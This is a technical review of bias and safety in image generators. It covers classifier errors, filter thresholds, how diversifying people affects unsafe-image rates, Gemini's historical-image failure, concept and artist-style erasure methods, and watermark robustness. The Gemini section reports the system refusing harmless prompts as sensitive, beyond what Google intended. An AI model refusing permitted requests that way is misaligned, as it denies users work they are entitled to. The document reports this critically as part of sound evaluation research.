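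A biased classifier would have affected what pictures showed as well as which ones were blocked, because OpenAI also used it to guide a second attempt at any picture it flagged. If the classifier treated ordinary women's clothing as racy, DALL·E 3 might have dressed women differently from men without the user knowing why.

### Adults mistaken for children

When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it did not allow users to edit uploaded photographs of children. To enforce this, a classifier sorted each upload into one of three categories: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports these results from a test on nearly 4,000 images:

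| Category | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Precision is how often an assigned label is correct, and recall is how often the classifier assigns a label to images that should have it. A recall of 0.776 means that the classifier failed to recognise about 206 of the 919 adults as adults. Only about 20 of the photorealistic people were not detected at all, so it must have labelled most of those 206, roughly one in five of all the adults, as children. It did not recognise about 33 of the 1,113 children as children.

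OpenAI deliberately tuned the classifier to count borderline cases as children. It acknowledges that this may affect adults who look younger, and at launch these adults could have been unable to edit their own photographs. The errors might also affect women or particular ethnic groups more often if the classifier tends to judge their faces as younger, but OpenAI gives no breakdown by sex or ethnicity.

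Adults probably make up a larger share of real uploads than of the test set, which would make wrong "child" labels more common. If 900 of every 1,000 people in uploaded photographs were adults, and one in five of those adults were mislabeled, there would be 180 wrong "child" labels alongside 97 correct ones. The number of wrong labels could be much lower if OpenAI chose unusually young-looking adults for its test.

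To protect children, OpenAI accepts that some adults won't be able to edit their holiday photos. That inconvenience is less serious than the abusive image someone could make of a child mistaken for an adult.

### The case for strict thresholds

That reasoning can be made exact. Let $p$ be the probability that a picture is harmful, $c_m$ the cost of missing a harmful picture and $c_b$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

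$$p > \frac{c_b}{c_b + c_m}$$

If missing harmful content is 50 times as bad as blocking harmless content, the developer should block anything with more than about a 2% chance of being harmful, even though most of what it blocks near that threshold will be harmless.

Some failures to block harmful images are at least as serious as wrongful blocks. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that girls in at least nine countries found in 2023 that male classmates had used AI to turn their photographs into nudes. The *Sora 2 System Card*, for OpenAI's video model, describes strict thresholds for content involving minors and limits on uploading pictures of realistic people.

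Looser text filters can also fail the people they are meant to spare from wrongful blocking, by letting through hate speech against them. On a dataset whose hate speech is mostly implicit, Jigsaw's filter wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

Using several filters can catch forbidden pictures that a single filter would miss. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), the filters for ChatGPT Images 2.0 caught 658 forbidden pictures, including 60 that only the prompt filter caught. But false positives also add up. If a prompt filter wrongly blocks 10% of requests about a group and an image filter wrongly blocks 15% of the remaining pictures, the group loses 23.5% of its permitted content.

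None of this justifies overestimating the risk of pictures of one group. Suppose permitted swimwear pictures have a 1% chance of being harmful, and the filter estimates this correctly for pictures of men but puts it at 5% for pictures of women. With a 2% threshold, it would block the pictures of women even though their actual risk is too low for the developer to consider blocking worthwhile.

### Narrowing the gap

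One repair is to set a separate threshold for each group. In the swimwear example, thresholds of 0.9 for women and 0.7 for men give false-positive rates of 5% and 4%, and the filter misses 5 and 6 of the 20 forbidden pictures, respectively. The filter then treats the two groups almost equally, but it lets through four more sexual pictures of women than before. The developer could instead lower the men's threshold to 0.5, which narrows the gap mainly by blocking more permitted pictures of men. Either way, the system must guess the gender of the person in the picture, and it will sometimes be wrong.

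Some evidence suggests that developers could choose better thresholds in general. On the implicit hate speech, Jigsaw's filter gave a random hateful sentence a higher score than a random harmless one 83% of the time, yet it classified only 62% of sentences correctly, which suggests that the threshold was in the wrong place. But neither Hartmann and colleagues nor Proebsting and colleagues tested separate thresholds for different groups.

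There is better evidence for balancing the training data, which means putting many identity words into the same harmless and harmful sentences so that the words no longer predict the label. Proebsting and colleagues report that OpenAI trained its text filter in roughly this way. When they tested the filter on template sentences, its false-positive ratio was 0 for men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians and disabled people, and 0.1 for non-Christians. The ratio was still 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people, so the filter wrongly flagged sentences that mentioned sexual orientation more often than the others.

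The test sentences resembled the templates used in training, which probably made the filter look better than it is, and no version was trained without templates for comparison. On more natural text, the filter still flagged non-Christian content too often. However, Hartmann and colleagues found OpenAI's filter the least biased of the five they compared in the word-swapping test, including on real sentences, so the benefit may extend beyond templates.

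A similar method could work for pictures. OpenAI pasted racy patches into harmless images to train DALL·E 3's classifier to detect small details. It also pasted harmless patches into other images so that the classifier wouldn't learn to flag every image with a pasted patch. Adding many permitted pictures of women in bras, at the beach or breastfeeding to the training data could stop a classifier from treating those features as signs of racy content, though OpenAI doesn't report trying this.

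The newest approach uses a model that reasons about context. Riccio and colleagues found that a model using text as well as images was better at telling artistic nudity from pornography. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a monitor trained to reason about a prompt's intent and the content policy, and analyses uploaded images together with the request. Such a system should recognise a breast-examination guide as medical.

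Whether reasoning makes a filter fairer is less clear. Two of the filters that Proebsting and colleagues tested were language models with written moderation instructions, and both wrongly flagged text about some groups more often than others. Anthropic's Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of the permitted plots and other longer texts about men, compared with 8% of such texts overall. Today's models are much more capable, but without an over-blocking rate for OpenAI's monitor, nobody outside the company can tell whether the gap has closed. Sending the monitor pairs of harmless prompts that differ only in who appears, such as a gay couple and a straight couple at a wedding, would measure the gap directly.

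## Diversifying people can bring back unwanted content

Strict filters and skewed unlearning data can make a model draw too few women. Correcting this may raise the overall share of unsafe images, even if the share within each group stays the same, because more of the images now show women, whom the model sexualises more often.

### How the mix of people affects the total

If a share $p_g$ of a model's images show group $g$, and a fraction $r_g$ of those images are unsafe, the overall unsafe rate is

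$$R = \sum_g p_g\,r_g$$

Suppose that 6% of a model's images of women and 1% of its images of men are unsafe (both rates are invented). If 20% of the people it draws are women, the overall unsafe rate is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.0%. If debiasing raises the share of women to 50%, the overall rate becomes 3.5%. A moderation team that tracks only the overall rate would see it rise by three-quarters after debiasing, and might ask to reverse the change.

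With two groups, the total changes by the shift in one group's share multiplied by the gap between the two rates, here 30 points times 5 points, or 1.5 points. Equal rates would therefore remove the conflict. If the model starts with too many women, balancing the groups lowers the total, from 4.5% at 70% women to 3.5% at 50%. To go from 20% women to an even split without raising the total, the developer has to halve the unsafe rate for women, from 6% to 3%.

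The formula holds the two rates fixed, but debiasing may change them too. A weight edit or an extra word in the prompt can introduce other associations along with the person. If debiasing also raised the rate for women to 8%, the total would reach 4.5%, with 1.5 points of the increase coming from the new mix and 1.0 from the higher rate. Separating these two effects requires counts for each group before and after debiasing.

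### Evidence that the rates differ

Some of the largest measured differences are between nationalities. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body" for 50 countries, generated 100 images for each and used a detector to find exposed genitalia. On average, 35% of the images contained nudity, but for Japan over 75% did. The training data was similarly skewed. Among the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

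The team chose the unusual prompt word "body" because its ambiguity would expose the model's associations. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used a plainer request for front-facing photos of people from 27 countries. They hadn't planned to study nudity, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 kept returning black squares, so they ran a detector on the results. The probability of a sexualised image was 0.77 for women from Venezuela, 0.39 for women from India and 0.16 for British women.

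If those figures carried over to an ordinary prompt, replacing a set of British women with equal numbers from the three countries would raise the average from 0.16 to 0.44. But they may not. Schramowski and colleagues found less nudity for countries in the Americas than for those in Europe, which is hard to reconcile with Venezuela's high score. The two experiments used different models and prompts, and one counted only exposed genitalia while the other counted suggestive pictures, so a developer can't safely rely on a group's rate from someone else's test.

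Women in professional settings matter more for debiasing, because developers usually try to add women there. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used non-sexual photographs of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives to test whether CLIP placed the women's pictures closer than the men's to descriptions of sex, relative to descriptions of the job. Eight of the nine CLIP models tested did so for business, seven for medicine and three for science. The largest effect was 1.20 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large.

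These are associations inside CLIP, and a photograph of a doctor isn't sexual just because CLIP places it close to a sexual description. But Stable Diffusion 1.x encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so the association can affect the images it generates. Wolfe and colleagues also tested image generation directly, though without professions. A classifier flagged 42% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a 18 year old girl" as sexualised, while the rate for boys did not exceed 9% at any age they tried.

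An early version of DALL·E 3, a commercial system, made suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, such as one about a person enjoying a picnic in the park. OpenAI saw this with every gender, but most noticeably with women. It published no rates for women or men, so readers can't tell how large the difference was.

Newer models don't clearly avoid the problem. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* compared 13,200 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with as many from version 3.5, and the detector flagged women more often than men in both sets. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found that a common method of improving pictures can widen the gap. They applied reward models, networks that score how good an image is, to three fast generators, including SDXL-Turbo. Their procedure repeatedly adjusts the starting noise to raise the finished picture's score, without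 changing the generator's weights.

After optimisation for PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, the unsafe rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. The prompts described ordinary scenes, such as someone holding a cellphone. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so the result doesn't depend entirely on one unsafe-image classifier. These increases would raise the invented rates from 6% to 25% for women and from 1% to 8% for men. Moving from 20% to 50% women would then raise the overall unsafe rate by 5.1 points instead of 1.5.

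The same kind of optimisation can undo diversity. Abdel Magid and colleagues started from noise that produced, for example, an Asian female doctor when the prompt said only "a doctor". Optimising for ImageReward changed 76% of the non-White people into people the study's classifier labelled White, and optimising for HPS, another reward model, changed 89%. A developer who diversifies a model and then optimises its images this way could lose much of the diversity, much as later training can undo a weight edit.

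Almost all these rates come from automatic detectors, so detector bias may explain part of the gap, as *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) acknowledges about its results for Stable Diffusion. Human judgments are less one-sided. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), negatively worded prompts led to more sexualised ratings regardless of gender, and neutral prompts for women tended to produce respectable, non-sexualised pictures. One of the models tested was trained only on images labelled safe, which may account for some of the difference.

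Which group has the higher rate also depends on the kind of harm. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, tried harmful prompts on ten Stable Diffusion models and found that Black people appeared disproportionately in violent images. So a developer who adds Black people to a model's pictures might see more violence and no more nudity. (Even this is a guess, because knowing who appears in violent images doesn't give the share of all images of Black people that are violent.)

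### The missing before-and-after test

No published experiment seems to have counted a model's unsafe images before and after debiasing, even in 2025 and 2026. There is direct evidence that rates of unsafe images differ between groups, at least for particular models, prompts and detectors. The claim that diversifying people raises the total number of unsafe images is an arithmetic inference from those rates.

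Some papers come close to testing this. *RespoDiff* (2025) presents one method for both debiasing and safety, and applies the debiasing to FLUX as well as to older models. It measures gender balance and unsafe images in separate tests, so the results show that the method does each job but not whether the balanced model produces more nudity.

Two earlier experiments gave conflicting results. When Wei and colleagues rebalanced the data used to unlearn nudity, both models they repaired drew women more often and produced somewhat more nudity, as the formula would predict. In the joint edit by Gandikota and colleagues, however, nudity fell further than with the nudity edit alone, even though the model also became more balanced. Neither experiment isolates the effect of diversifying people, because the first also changed what the models had unlearned, and the second measured gender on prompts about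 professions but nudity on a different set of prompts.

The experiment would be fairly cheap. A researcher could run the same occupation prompts through a model before and after debiasing and have people label each image for gender and unsafe content. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe images from 2.0% to 3.5% would require about 1,900 images from each version. Detecting a change within one group would require more, because only some of the images show that group.

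### Making each group's pictures safer

To avoid choosing between diversity and safety, a developer can try to lower the unsafe rate within the worst-affected group. Schramowski and colleagues designed Safe Latent Diffusion for moderation, but it also reduced the differences in that rate between countries.

Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction to the two that ordinary guidance makes at each step. It bases this one on a written list of unwanted content that runs from hate and violence to nudity and vandalism, and pushes the picture away from it:

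$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing) - \gamma\big), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big(\epsilon(u) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon(\varnothing)$, $\epsilon(c)$ and $\epsilon(u)$ are the noise predictions with an empty prompt, the user's prompt and the list, $s$ is the ordinary guidance scale, and $\mu$ decides how strongly to correct each component. It is zero wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the unsafe one by more than a small threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the distance between the two predictions, up to a limit of 1. (The published formula for $\mu$ has a "max" where the accompanying text describes a cap.)

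In the earlier guidance example, the predictions were 2 without the prompt and 3 with it, which gave 7 at a scale of 5. If the unsafe prediction is 4 and the correction is at full strength, $\gamma$ is 2 and the result is 2 + 5 × (1 − 2) = −3. If the unsafe prediction is 1, $\mu$ is zero and the component stays at 7.

With the "strong" setting, the share of nude images fell from over 75% to 12.0% for Japan and from 35% to 9.25% on average across all 50 countries. Before moderation, shifting 30% of a model's images from an average country to Japan would have added at least 12 percentage points to the overall share of nude images. After moderation, the same shift would add less than one point, so diversifying would bring back much less nudity. This is direct evidence that moderation can reduce a harm that falls mainly on one group.

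Countries whose images contained more nudity before moderation still tended to have more afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. Schramowski and colleagues also tried Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. The national differences were smaller than in version 1.4, but applying guidance to version 1.4 reduced them more than filtering did, and combining the two worked best. The researchers still advise against removing all unsafe images from training, because guidance can steer a model away from nudity only if the model has learned what nudity looks like.

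The strong setting starts the correction only after seven steps, when the rough composition already exists. That delay should help keep the same person in the picture while changing their clothes, although the published results don't include a count of women and men. Stronger settings add more clothes. The medium one tended to turn nudity into a bikini, while the strong one produced something closer to a dress.

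DALL·E 3's guided second attempt is a related repair, but it runs only after the classifier has flagged a picture as racy. OpenAI based it on classifier guidance, whose general form, adapted to avoid a category, is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) + w\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p(\text{racy}\mid z_t)$$

where $w$ sets the strength and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise at step $t$. The gradient points towards changes that would make the picture look racier to the classifier. Adding it to the predicted noise causes the sampler to remove those features along with the noise.

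OpenAI measured a rate of 0.7% on adversarial prompts at launch but didn't publish an earlier rate for comparison, so the figure doesn't show how much resampling helped. It also didn't report the rate separately for women. Ideally, resampling would return the same woman, suitably dressed. It has a reasonable chance of doing that when the prompt says "a woman", because the second attempt uses the same words. If the prompt says "a person", resampling could make the picture safer by drawing a man instead.

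### Diversity by rewriting prompts

The system as well as the user often determines whether the prompt says "a woman". In July 2022, OpenAI began applying a diversity technique to DALL·E 2 whenever a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". The technique worked at the system level and didn't require a new model. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The announcement gives only this ratio, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also gives no information on whether unsafe images became more common.

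DALL·E 3 made the rewriting explicit by having ChatGPT expand a user's request into a detailed prompt. OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to describe people more diversely when the user hadn't specified their characteristics, because the model's default images showed too many women, white people and young people. Balancing the genders would therefore have reduced the share of women, whose images were most often racy, so on average the fairness fix would also have helped the safety goal. The two could still conflict for prompts such as "a ceo", where a model may draw mostly men.

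OpenAI tested how well different setups followed its guidelines for varied prompts, using scores that are meaningful only relative to each other. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Having a second language model rewrite the prompt again raised it to 75.3 with GPT-4 and 77.1 with a smaller model trained for the job. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0, citing latency, performance and user experience. The second rewrite would have made users wait longer for every picture.

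Rewriting also added human attributes where they didn't belong. One prompt described tiny potato kings outside a palace made of golden potatoes, and the rewritten version placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. OpenAI calls this over-grounding. It intended to add detail only to prompts that needed it, but early versions sometimes misidentified those prompts.

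Adding a single word to a prompt can affect more than the person it describes. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a prompt about an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park, the blurred background changed as well as the man. In another prompt, describing a guitarist as "Asian" also influenced the appearance of the violinist beside him. Debiasing might therefore change the unsafe rate. If a model associates "Japanese" with nudity as strongly as Stable Diffusion 1.4 did, adding the word to diversify people could also make nudity more likely.

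### Gemini's historical images

Nudity isn't the only unwanted content that diversification can produce. In February 2024, Google switched off images of people in its Gemini app about three weeks after launching the feature, because some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave the company's explanation. (Prabhakar Raghavan was then a senior vice president at Google.)

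Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent images, sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. It had also tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world might ask for football players or a person walking a dog. According to Raghavan, this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". A historical prompt can determine who should appear without mentioning race or gender. A system that adds diversity whenever a prompt doesn't specify either will also diversify a group of 18th-century politicians. The result can be offensive as well as inaccurate, for instance when it places members of a persecuted group among their persecutors.

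Gemini also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts as sensitive. Raghavan says the company did not want it to refuse to generate images of any particular group, and that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one. He doesn't say why Gemini became so cautious. The tuning against violent and sexual images could have contributed, or the system might have learned to treat any mention of race as a warning sign, as some text filters do.

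Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on. In a note to staff reported by Michigan Public (2024), its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would make structural changes, update its product guidelines, improve its launch process and do more evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI had a specific test for ahistorical images by 2025.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence of this kind of error. The researchers compiled 756 cases of groups in historical events, using Wikipedia to establish which races or genders were present. They asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to depict each group, with and without an instruction to be diverse, and used a classifier to label the faces. They couldn't include Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating images of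 people.

The table shows DALL·E 3's results with one of the two diversity instructions tested. Accuracy is the share of all possible groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. Excess diversity is the number of groups shown minus the number actually present, divided by the number of possible groups.

| Prompt | Race accuracy | Excess racial diversity | Gender accuracy | Excess gender diversity |
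|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| With diversity instruction | 56.4% | 31.0% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| With instruction and Wikipedia facts | 69.5% | 14.4% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

Across the classifier's seven racial categories, the diversity instruction raised the average excess from about 1.3 groups per picture to 2.2. Even without the instruction, DALL·E 3 was therefore adding groups that weren't there.

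Wan and colleagues report a 182% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity. That figure averages increases of about 50% and 63% for race and just over 300% for gender, where the starting value was very small. For one gender instruction, they report identical results for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The other gender instruction gave DALL·E 3 a similar increase, so the main finding probably still holds.

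Their fix uses a language model to identify who was present, either from its training or from Wikipedia passages, and to add the relevant facts to the prompt before the image model draws anything. With Wikipedia, DALL·E 3 was more accurate than with the plain prompt, even though the diversity instruction was still there. Step-by-step reasoning alone recovered most of the lost accuracy for race but much less for gender. But all 756 cases are historical, so they don't measure whether a request for "a doctor" still produces a varied set of people once this fact-checking step is added.

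## Removing artist styles and marking outputs

Removing artists' styles is much more likely than marking outputs to interfere with fairness and moderation, because it changes weights that also affect who appears in a picture and what they wear.

### Why an artist is hard to remove cleanly

A cat takes up only part of a picture, so a model can leave it out and still draw the sofa it was sitting on. Van Gogh's style affects the whole canvas, and his name is also associated with subjects such as sunflowers and cypress trees. A developer might want to remove his brushwork without removing the sunflowers, but the prompt's embedding mixes the two together.

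If UCE redirects Van Gogh's name to "art" and preserves no other artists, the formula shifts every other concept in the same direction, in proportion to its similarity to Van Gogh. Suppose all embeddings have the same length and the general penalty on change is small. An artist whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to Van Gogh's (1 would mean the same direction) shifts about 80% as far as Van Gogh does. A subject such as "sunflowers", at 0.3, shifts about 30% as far.

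Wei, Nakashima and Garcia measured this kind of damage in *EMMA* by erasing 79 objects and 40 artists, then checking whether the model could still produce others picked at random. When UCE removed an object, recognition of other objects fell only from 94.4% to 93.4%, but when it removed an artist, recognition of other artists fell from 67.5% to 39.7%. Artist recognition fell to 31.3% with ESD and 62.4% with MACE.

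Styles can be easier to remove than objects. In *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark of styles and objects, the FMN method removed styles 88% of the time and objects only 46% of the time. The benchmark also suggests that removing objects with ESD damages styles more than removing styles damages objects. Removing weapons for content moderation might therefore also damage artistic styles.

A method can also damage other artists' styles while barely affecting the one it targets. Upman et al. compared methods for erasing Van Gogh's style and found that Concept Ablation (CA), an older fine-tuning method, lowered the CLIP score for his name only from 29.21 to 28.80. The FID, presumably measured against the original model's pictures, was 138.72 for Monet and between 70 and 74 for Picasso, Warhol and Caravaggio. A newer method, AdaVD, lowered Van Gogh's CLIP score to 24.87 with an FID of only 2.66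 for Monet.

### From one artist to a thousand

Gandikota and colleagues tested how many artists UCE can erase from one model. Out of 1,000 artists, they erased some and put the rest on the preservation list. They then generated pictures from 30,000 captions of everyday photographs, so the scores below show damage to pictures from ordinary prompts. LPIPS measures how much the pictures changed.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
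|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

The test has no data points between 100 and 500 erasures, so the collapse could be gradual or sudden. One hint is that pictures in the styles of artists on neither list changed little after 50 erasures and more after 100, and visibly lost quality after about 300.

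Each additional erasure in the test also shortens the preservation list by one artist. In a separate test, Gandikota and colleagues erased only 10 artists and varied the number preserved. Preserving at least 500 left other artists almost unaffected. The 500-artist edit also preserved 500, so a short preservation list can't fully explain its failure.

Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a "critical mass" of artists to keep its general abilities. Another possible explanation is geometric. If 500 artists' names pointed in independent directions, the edit would push about two-thirds of the 768-dimensional embedding space toward a single output, "art". It would be hard to keep such an edit from affecting words for people and professions.

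This kind of damage would undermine the other goals and could also make the model appear to meet them better than it does. If a prompt for "a doctor" no longer reliably produces a doctor, or even a person, UCE's debiasing loop adjusts the weights using meaningless counts. The nudity rate could also fall only because bodies are no longer recognisable.

The joint edit removed 100 artists, which is just within the safe range. Nobody seems to have repeated it with 300 or 500. If every concept had equal weight, 500 artists would outweigh the 35 professions by about 14 to 1. A developer could give the professions more weight, but this would probably weaken the erasure.

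A company that honoured a request from every artist whose style a model can mimic would far exceed UCE's limit. ACE's null-space edit handles long lists better, but requests that arrive one at a time are harder. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Compositional Concepts Erasing* that repeated unlearning often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it was supposed to keep. They try to remove particular combinations of object and style, a narrower task that earlier methods weren't designed for.

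### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Average scores on ordinary captions can miss damage to the concepts closest to the erased one. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark for detecting this damage. It has over 100 concepts, grouped by how they relate to the one being erased. Some look similar (cat and tiger), some belong to the same category (goldfish and guppy), and some come in pairs (sun and moon). The benchmark matches each of 15 artists with others who worked in a similar style.

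The team applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wrote more than ten prompts per concept, generated ten images from each, and used CLIP to check whether the images showed the right concept. The table compares their results for similar artists with those from *EMMA*, which used a classifier trained on artistic styles.

| Model | Similar artists, EraseBench | Similar artists, *EMMA* | Similar objects, *EMMA* |
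|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.0% | 68.7% | 94.5% |
| UCE | 61.0% | 30.2% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 49.2% | 58.1% | 79.4% |
| ESD | 40.3% | 20.0% | 74.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 27.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Receler | 22.8% | not tested | not tested |

In EraseBench, all five methods damaged the styles of artists similar to the erased one, and each damaged them more than it damaged similar-looking objects. UCE preserved similar artists' styles better than MACE in EraseBench but much worse in *EMMA*. The two benchmarks used different classifiers, artists and erasure settings, so a developer shouldn't choose a method from one benchmark alone.

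Eleven participants also compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that should have been preserved. They judged the original model's pictures better and less distorted than UCE's, even though UCE had preserved neighbouring concepts best in the automatic test.

Adding neighbouring concepts to the retain set can help protect them, but it can also weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and gradually added tigers and panthers to the retain set, images of the big cats improved but house cats began to reappear. Redirecting Van Gogh to "Post-Impressionism" instead of an empty prompt didn't reliably protect similar painters. Erasing a concept together with its synonyms raised a score for the absence of visual defects from 71.9% to 78.3%.

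Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, call this problem adjacency. Their goal is to bring the probability of generating the target close to zero while leaving the probability of generating each neighbour roughly unchanged. Their method, FADE, finds the neighbours automatically. It generates pictures of every candidate concept, averages their features from an image encoder, and picks the candidates most similar to the target. It then trains a small add-on to the model to minimise

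$$L = \lambda_{\text{er}}L_{\text{er}} + \lambda_{\text{adj}}L_{\text{adj}} + \lambda_{\text{guid}}L_{\text{guid}}$$

The erasing loss $L_{\text{er}}$ moves the model's noise prediction for the target away from its old value and closer to the neighbours' predictions. The adjacency loss $L_{\text{adj}}$ penalises any change in the neighbours, and the guidance loss $L_{\text{guid}}$ pulls the target towards an empty concept. The $\lambda$ values weight each loss.

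Thakral and colleagues removed nine concepts (dog breeds, flower species and bird species) one at a time and checked the five nearest neighbours of each. On average, UCE removed 99% of the target but left only 45% of the neighbours recognisable. Receler removed all of the target but left only 2% of the neighbours recognisable. SPM left 78% recognisable, partly because it removed only 70% of the target. FADE removed almost all of the target and left 93% of the neighbours recognisable.

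That result probably overstates how well FADE works, since the main test seems to use the same neighbours that FADE was trained to protect. When 40 people judged the pictures, FADE still came first, but its score for balancing erasure and retention was 59, compared with 95 or more when automatic classifiers judged them.

Thakral and colleagues didn't test FADE on artists, where its erasing loss could cause a problem. Making a spaniel look more like other spaniels is harmless, but if a request for Van Gogh produced something closer to Cézanne, the model would have moved the copying from one artist to another. With living artists, that could create a new complaint. The guidance loss works against this, but only a test on artists would show whether it is strong enough.

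Recent improvements in style removal are modest. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) changes how unlearning chooses the random noise it trains on. For two methods that already removed every target style, this raised recognition of other styles by 1.2 and 2.4 percentage points, and of other content by 2.9 and 2.1.

### Does removing an artist change who appears?

Artists painted different kinds of people, so removing their styles could change who appears in a model's pictures. In EraseBench, erasing Degas's style visibly changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt, one of the few women on the benchmark's list of artists. A model that loses Cassatt's style might also draw fewer mothers and children, whom she often painted.

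The closest direct evidence comes from *EMMA*, which repeated its gender test after each kind of erasure. Higher scores mean that "a person" looks more like a man. The original model scored 0.005.

| Method | Artists removed | Celebrities removed | Objects removed | Unsafe content removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| ESD | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| UCE | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
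| MACE | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Three of the four methods moved "a person" further towards men when they removed artists than when they removed unsafe content. This is surprising because nudity removal has received much more attention as a cause of gender bias. But ESD caused an even larger shift when it removed everyday objects, so its effect may come from general damage to the model and have little to do with whom the artists painted. The race scores changed only slightly, and in both directions.

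The test has other limits. Its prompts describe everyday scenes, such as a person walking down a street with an umbrella, and it uses only 15 sets of them for gender. It includes no prompts for paintings, where removing an artist's style should matter most. The ten artists whose styles it removes all come from Western movements between the Renaissance and Impressionism.

Tests of celebrity removal rarely measure effects on groups. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) criticises an earlier evaluation for using only three white men as celebrities and only Van Gogh as an artist. The 2026 paper uses four celebrities, including Barack Obama and Rihanna.

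Upman et al. point out that removing one face can easily affect others because the model builds them from shared features. When AdaVD erased Bruce Lee, the FID was 13.11 for Tom Cruise and between 5 and 7 for three women. CARE reduced all four figures, but Cruise's images still changed the most. This would fit side effects that depend on gender, as in the classifiers that forgot young women, but four faces are far too few to establish it.

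There is even less evidence about nudity in art. One EraseBench test erases "nudity" and then asks for the Venus de Milo, and another erases "kimono" and asks for a hanbok, a traditional Korean garment. Separate results for these pairs would show whether moderation or erasure damages cultural subjects, but Amara and colleagues report only scores that combine several such pairs with the success of the erasure. Erasing a painter known for nudes could also affect moderation. If the model kept the subject but lost the painted look, its nudes might become more photographic, and a filter would be more likely to block them.

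No published experiment seems to have counted who appears in a model's art before and after artists, fictional characters or celebrities are erased from the model. A researcher could choose artists who each mostly painted a different group of people, including women artists and artists from outside Europe, and erase each artist from a separate copy of a model. Every copy would get the same starting noise and the same prompts without artists' names, such as "an oil portrait of a merchant" or "a marble statue of a goddess". People would record whether each image shows a person and, if so, the person's gender, apparent ethnicity, clothing and nudity.

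The experiment would need control copies of the model with unrelated objects erased, because the ESD result suggests that any edit might shift the gender balance of the people pictured. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in women's share from 50% to 40%, the experiment would need about 390 pictures of people from each copy.

### Which marks a model edit can disturb

A mark's source determines whether a later edit to the model can disturb it. Changing the model's weights can't damage metadata, although a screenshot of the output won't include it.

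An invisible watermark added after generation is also fairly safe. A separate program makes tiny changes to the pixels in a pattern that a detector can recognise, and it can mark a debiased model's pictures in the same way as the original's. However, *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) warns that ordinary editing with a diffusion model can remove such a watermark by accident, because the editor adds noise and then rebuilds a plausible picture, and the faint pattern may not survive. A system that redraws unsafe parts of a picture should therefore add the watermark last.

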